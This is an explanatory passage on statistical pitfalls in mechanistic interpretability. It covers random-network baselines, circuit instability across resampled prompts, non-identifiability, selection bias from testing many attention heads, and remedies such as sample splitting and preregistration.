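The paper proposes running the full analysis on randomized copies of the network too, and computing a p-value from the trained network's rank among them, as in the CRT. With 100 copies, the results for probes were:

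| What the probe predicts | Model | Layers that beat the randomized copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | None |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Location of a place | Pythia-160M | Final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, so the conclusion depended on the choice of baseline. For locations, the randomized copies kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. A researcher who compared the results only with guessing would have attributed all of this to the network's layers.

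BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. Its later layers increasingly outperformed the randomized copies, and the test may have missed a real difference.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia models with random weights often got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs from trained models. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs from a trained and a random Pythia-1B. Those from the trained model did slightly better on interpretability scores and clearly better on most metrics that use labels. But SAEs from the random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether ablating a concept's latents affects only the probe for that concept. An ablation can therefore look precise in a network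 that does nothing useful, if the outcome measured is a probe's reading instead of the network's behavior.

### Harder comparisons

A fully random network is an easy opponent. Training changes almost everything about a network, so beating a random one shows only that training mattered somehow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this is "a low bar" and lists alternatives that leave more of the network or the analysis intact:

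- Randomizing a single block tests whether that block adds anything to what the earlier layers supply.
- Rotating a layer's activations at random preserves what a linear probe can read but mixes the individual units, so it tests whether particular units are special.
- A partly trained checkpoint shows whether the finding was already there before training finished.
- Shuffling the labels tests whether the analysis would find structure in arbitrary categories.

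*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls for claims that a direction in the activations carries a particular cue. The first fits a direction to shuffled labels with the same procedure, to test whether the fitting alone could produce the effect. The second draws a random direction from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, to test whether any typical direction would produce the effect just as well.

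A fully random network is almost useless as a control for claims of necessity. With random weights, GPT-2 small would have an average logit difference near zero on IOI, so ablating a head could hardly lower it. Ablating random components of the trained network, as in the earlier tests, is a much more demanding comparison.

### What a correction for multiple tests can repair

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples here apply them to components.

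| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The top-ranked head changes with the sample of prompts | More data, repeated runs, correction for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | No small circuit reproduces the behavior, but the researcher reports the best one | Reporting how badly the best explanation fits |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits fit equally well | Different interventions, or reporting both circuits |
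| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe can read sentiment, and the researcher concludes that the network uses it | A suitable control, or a direct test of the claim |

Correcting for multiple tests fixes only part of the first failure and none of the other three. It limits false positives from testing many components, but it doesn't make a ranking from 50 prompts stable. In the random BERT, a correction should remove the correlations, but a probe would still predict sentiment even though the network doesn't use it. Enkhbayar's study of sentiment latents had the same problem.

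### Two explanations that fit perfectly

The paper's deeper objection is non-identifiability. The main cause of non-identifiability in ablation studies is **overdetermination**, when several parts of a network can each produce the behavior alone. In the paper's example, the network's input X is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1.

Suppose a researcher looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output when everything outside it is set to zero. Circuits {A} and {B} both do so perfectly. Because they are mirror images, the researcher can't choose between them by testing more prompts or by preferring the simpler one. A researcher who found {A} first and called it the mechanism would be wrong, even though every measurement was correct.

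Interventions on single components resolve this case. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if {B} were the circuit, because A would play no part. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains. An ordinary necessity test would also work here. If {A} were the circuit, ablating A would destroy the behavior, and the behavior survives. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

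This is a serious objection to calling something "the" circuit for a task. It is a weaker objection to a fully specified claim about head 9.9, because the average effect of a given ablation on given prompts has a single true value. The paper accepts that the effects of interventions have true values, and disputes only that a large effect shows where the mechanism is.

### Repeating the search on resampled prompts

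In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much circuits vary in practice. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, using fast methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients. To see how the results depended on the data, they sampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets and repeated the search on each.

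Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from resampled prompts had an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 72% of their edges. The average overlap was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. One would expect new datasets of the same size to cause about as much variation as resampled ones, so these averages may not be directly comparable.

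Changing the search method had larger effects. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges (an overlap of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On IOI, two other settings produced circuits that shared one edge. But those circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% or more of the prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether circuits that can do the task are stable.

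Méloux and colleagues didn't test whether their circuits fail on the same prompts, so similar error rates are the only evidence that the circuits share a function. They also note that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because some of it could come from small samples or crude estimates. When they measured effects exactly, by ablating edges one at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean, so this variation matters little for a claim about the average effect. The gradient estimates were noisier, and when a cutoff is applied, a small change in an edge's score can decide whether the edge is included in the circuit.

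They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8.

### Different edges, similar performance

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only the words in the prompts. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a control set that mixed the bands. They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time as long as the output barely changes. They ran the search three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, using new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

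In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. This gap was small in every model, so most of the variation came from repeating the search rather than from the kind of word.

The circuits nevertheless performed similarly. On average, they were only 2–3 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues conclude that the structural differences don't reflect different computations.

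Each of the 75 circuits also passed a strict necessity test. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to one right answer out of 225 in the other six. So very different sets of edges can all be necessary, probably because they contain the same core. The test doesn't show whether the model needs the other edges in a circuit, and in the four larger models, 52–79% of edges were missing from at least one repeat of the same search. An edge's presence in a discovered circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model needs it.

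Researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, to check that their method could detect a real difference. They used the six models in which ablations had confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to 58% when a circuit for one rule was used for the other.

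Two details weaken the claim of a single mechanism. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 80–86% on their own bands, while circuits found on common words averaged 72% on those bands. Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band help the other bands almost as much as their own, but the gains they list equal the entire gap between the shared core and the full circuit. The gains therefore seem to come from all the edges outside the core, including many that several bands share.

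### When almost everything varies

*Explanation Multiplicity* planned 18,480 analyses of the indirect object identification (IOI) task, varying seven choices at once. Of these, 15,840 ran and 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time, and still did 59% of the time when all analyses used the same metric. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers (41% of analyses), and the second most common placed it in late layers (28%).

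Much of the variation came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap above 0.001 with one of 10,000. Among circuits of equal size, statements about the layers alone differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits found by the searches therefore agreed more often than random circuits did, but not reliably enough to show where the behavior is located.

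According to the paper, the circuits are also not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is barely more often than expected by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies examined circuits of different quality. Outside the smallest model, all of Makou and colleagues' circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy fell as low as 51%, when guessing between the two names would give 50%. Circuits that perform close to chance can't be expected to agree much. These results show that defensible settings often produce poor circuits, which is a different problem from finding several good ones.

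The two papers also used different standards for deciding whether circuits share a function. Makou and colleagues mainly compared average accuracy, while *Explanation Multiplicity* required circuits to succeed on the same prompts. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero. Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts in the four larger models, but kappa was near zero within a band and 0.15–0.27 between bands, so their circuits weren't interchangeable by the stricter standard either.

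Kappa may also be too low in both studies. Repeated runs used different prompts, and if the analysis matched the first prompt of one run with the first prompt of another, agreement would be at chance level whatever the circuits computed. This would explain why circuits from the same band agreed less than circuits from different bands.

The findings are compatible because good circuits for one task can have similar accuracy and share a core, yet fail on different prompts. Whether they count as one mechanism depends on how much those failures matter. A sensible first test of necessity is to take the edges that recur across repeated searches and ablate them in the full network.

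### Choosing and testing on separate prompts

The more components a researcher tests, the more likely it is that one will look necessary by chance. Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the same prompts, no head has any effect, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.14. The largest apparent drop in the logit difference will average about 0.37, just above the 0.36 margin for calling a head necessary.

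Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and they call using the same data to choose a question and answer it "double dipping". In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for whichever of many candidates looked best. When no candidate had an effect, the intervals contained the selected candidate's true value less than 1% of the time. This rose to 89% when effects were strong, because the right candidate was nearly always selected.

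A Bonferroni correction is only a partial solution. In a simulation with one real effect, the corrected 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected. Neufeld and colleagues argue that the 90% guarantee should hold whichever candidate is selected.

The same inflation appears in real networks. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) searched the 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B for the one whose representation of demographic groups best matched survey differences between them. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45, which fell to 0.21–0.32 on data not used to choose it. For age and political party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.59–0.63. These are associations rather than ablation effects, but picking the largest of many ablation effects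 inflates the estimate in the same way.

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means choosing components on one set of prompts and testing them on another. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) screened heads on one set, ranked them on a second, took replacement values from a third, and measured the final effect on prompts with new names and sentence templates. New templates matter because a head chosen because of a quirk in one template would pass the test again on other prompts built from that template.

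*Circuit Condensation* (2026) held out 1,000 test prompts until after the circuits were selected. All 96 selected circuits had accuracy within five percentage points of the original model's on the selection data, and 91 of them also did on the held-out prompts.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) notes that splitting the data reduces statistical power, because each stage uses only part of it. This is a minor problem for IOI, where researchers can generate more prompts, but a much bigger one for a fixed benchmark such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

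### Writing the plan down first

A researcher who tries five metrics and reports only the best can get a misleading result even on fresh prompts. Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before running the test, makes such choices visible. The plan for *Explanation Multiplicity* specified the settings and thresholds and included two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome. When one of the seven discovery methods crashed on every run, the paper reported the failure instead of quietly replacing the method.

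A measure can be poor even if it was registered in advance. In the planned comparison, statements from discovered circuits disagreed more often than those from random circuits of matching sizes (73% against 68%). But random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component, so they all produce the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, statements from discovered circuits disagreed less often than those from random ones (27% against 42%). The paper reports both results, so readers can see which comparison was planned and why it misleads.

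For head 9.9, the plan could name several replacement values, such as a mean and a fitted constant, and require a drop of at least 0.36 with each. If only some of them produced that drop, the researcher would have to report that the claim holds only for those replacements.
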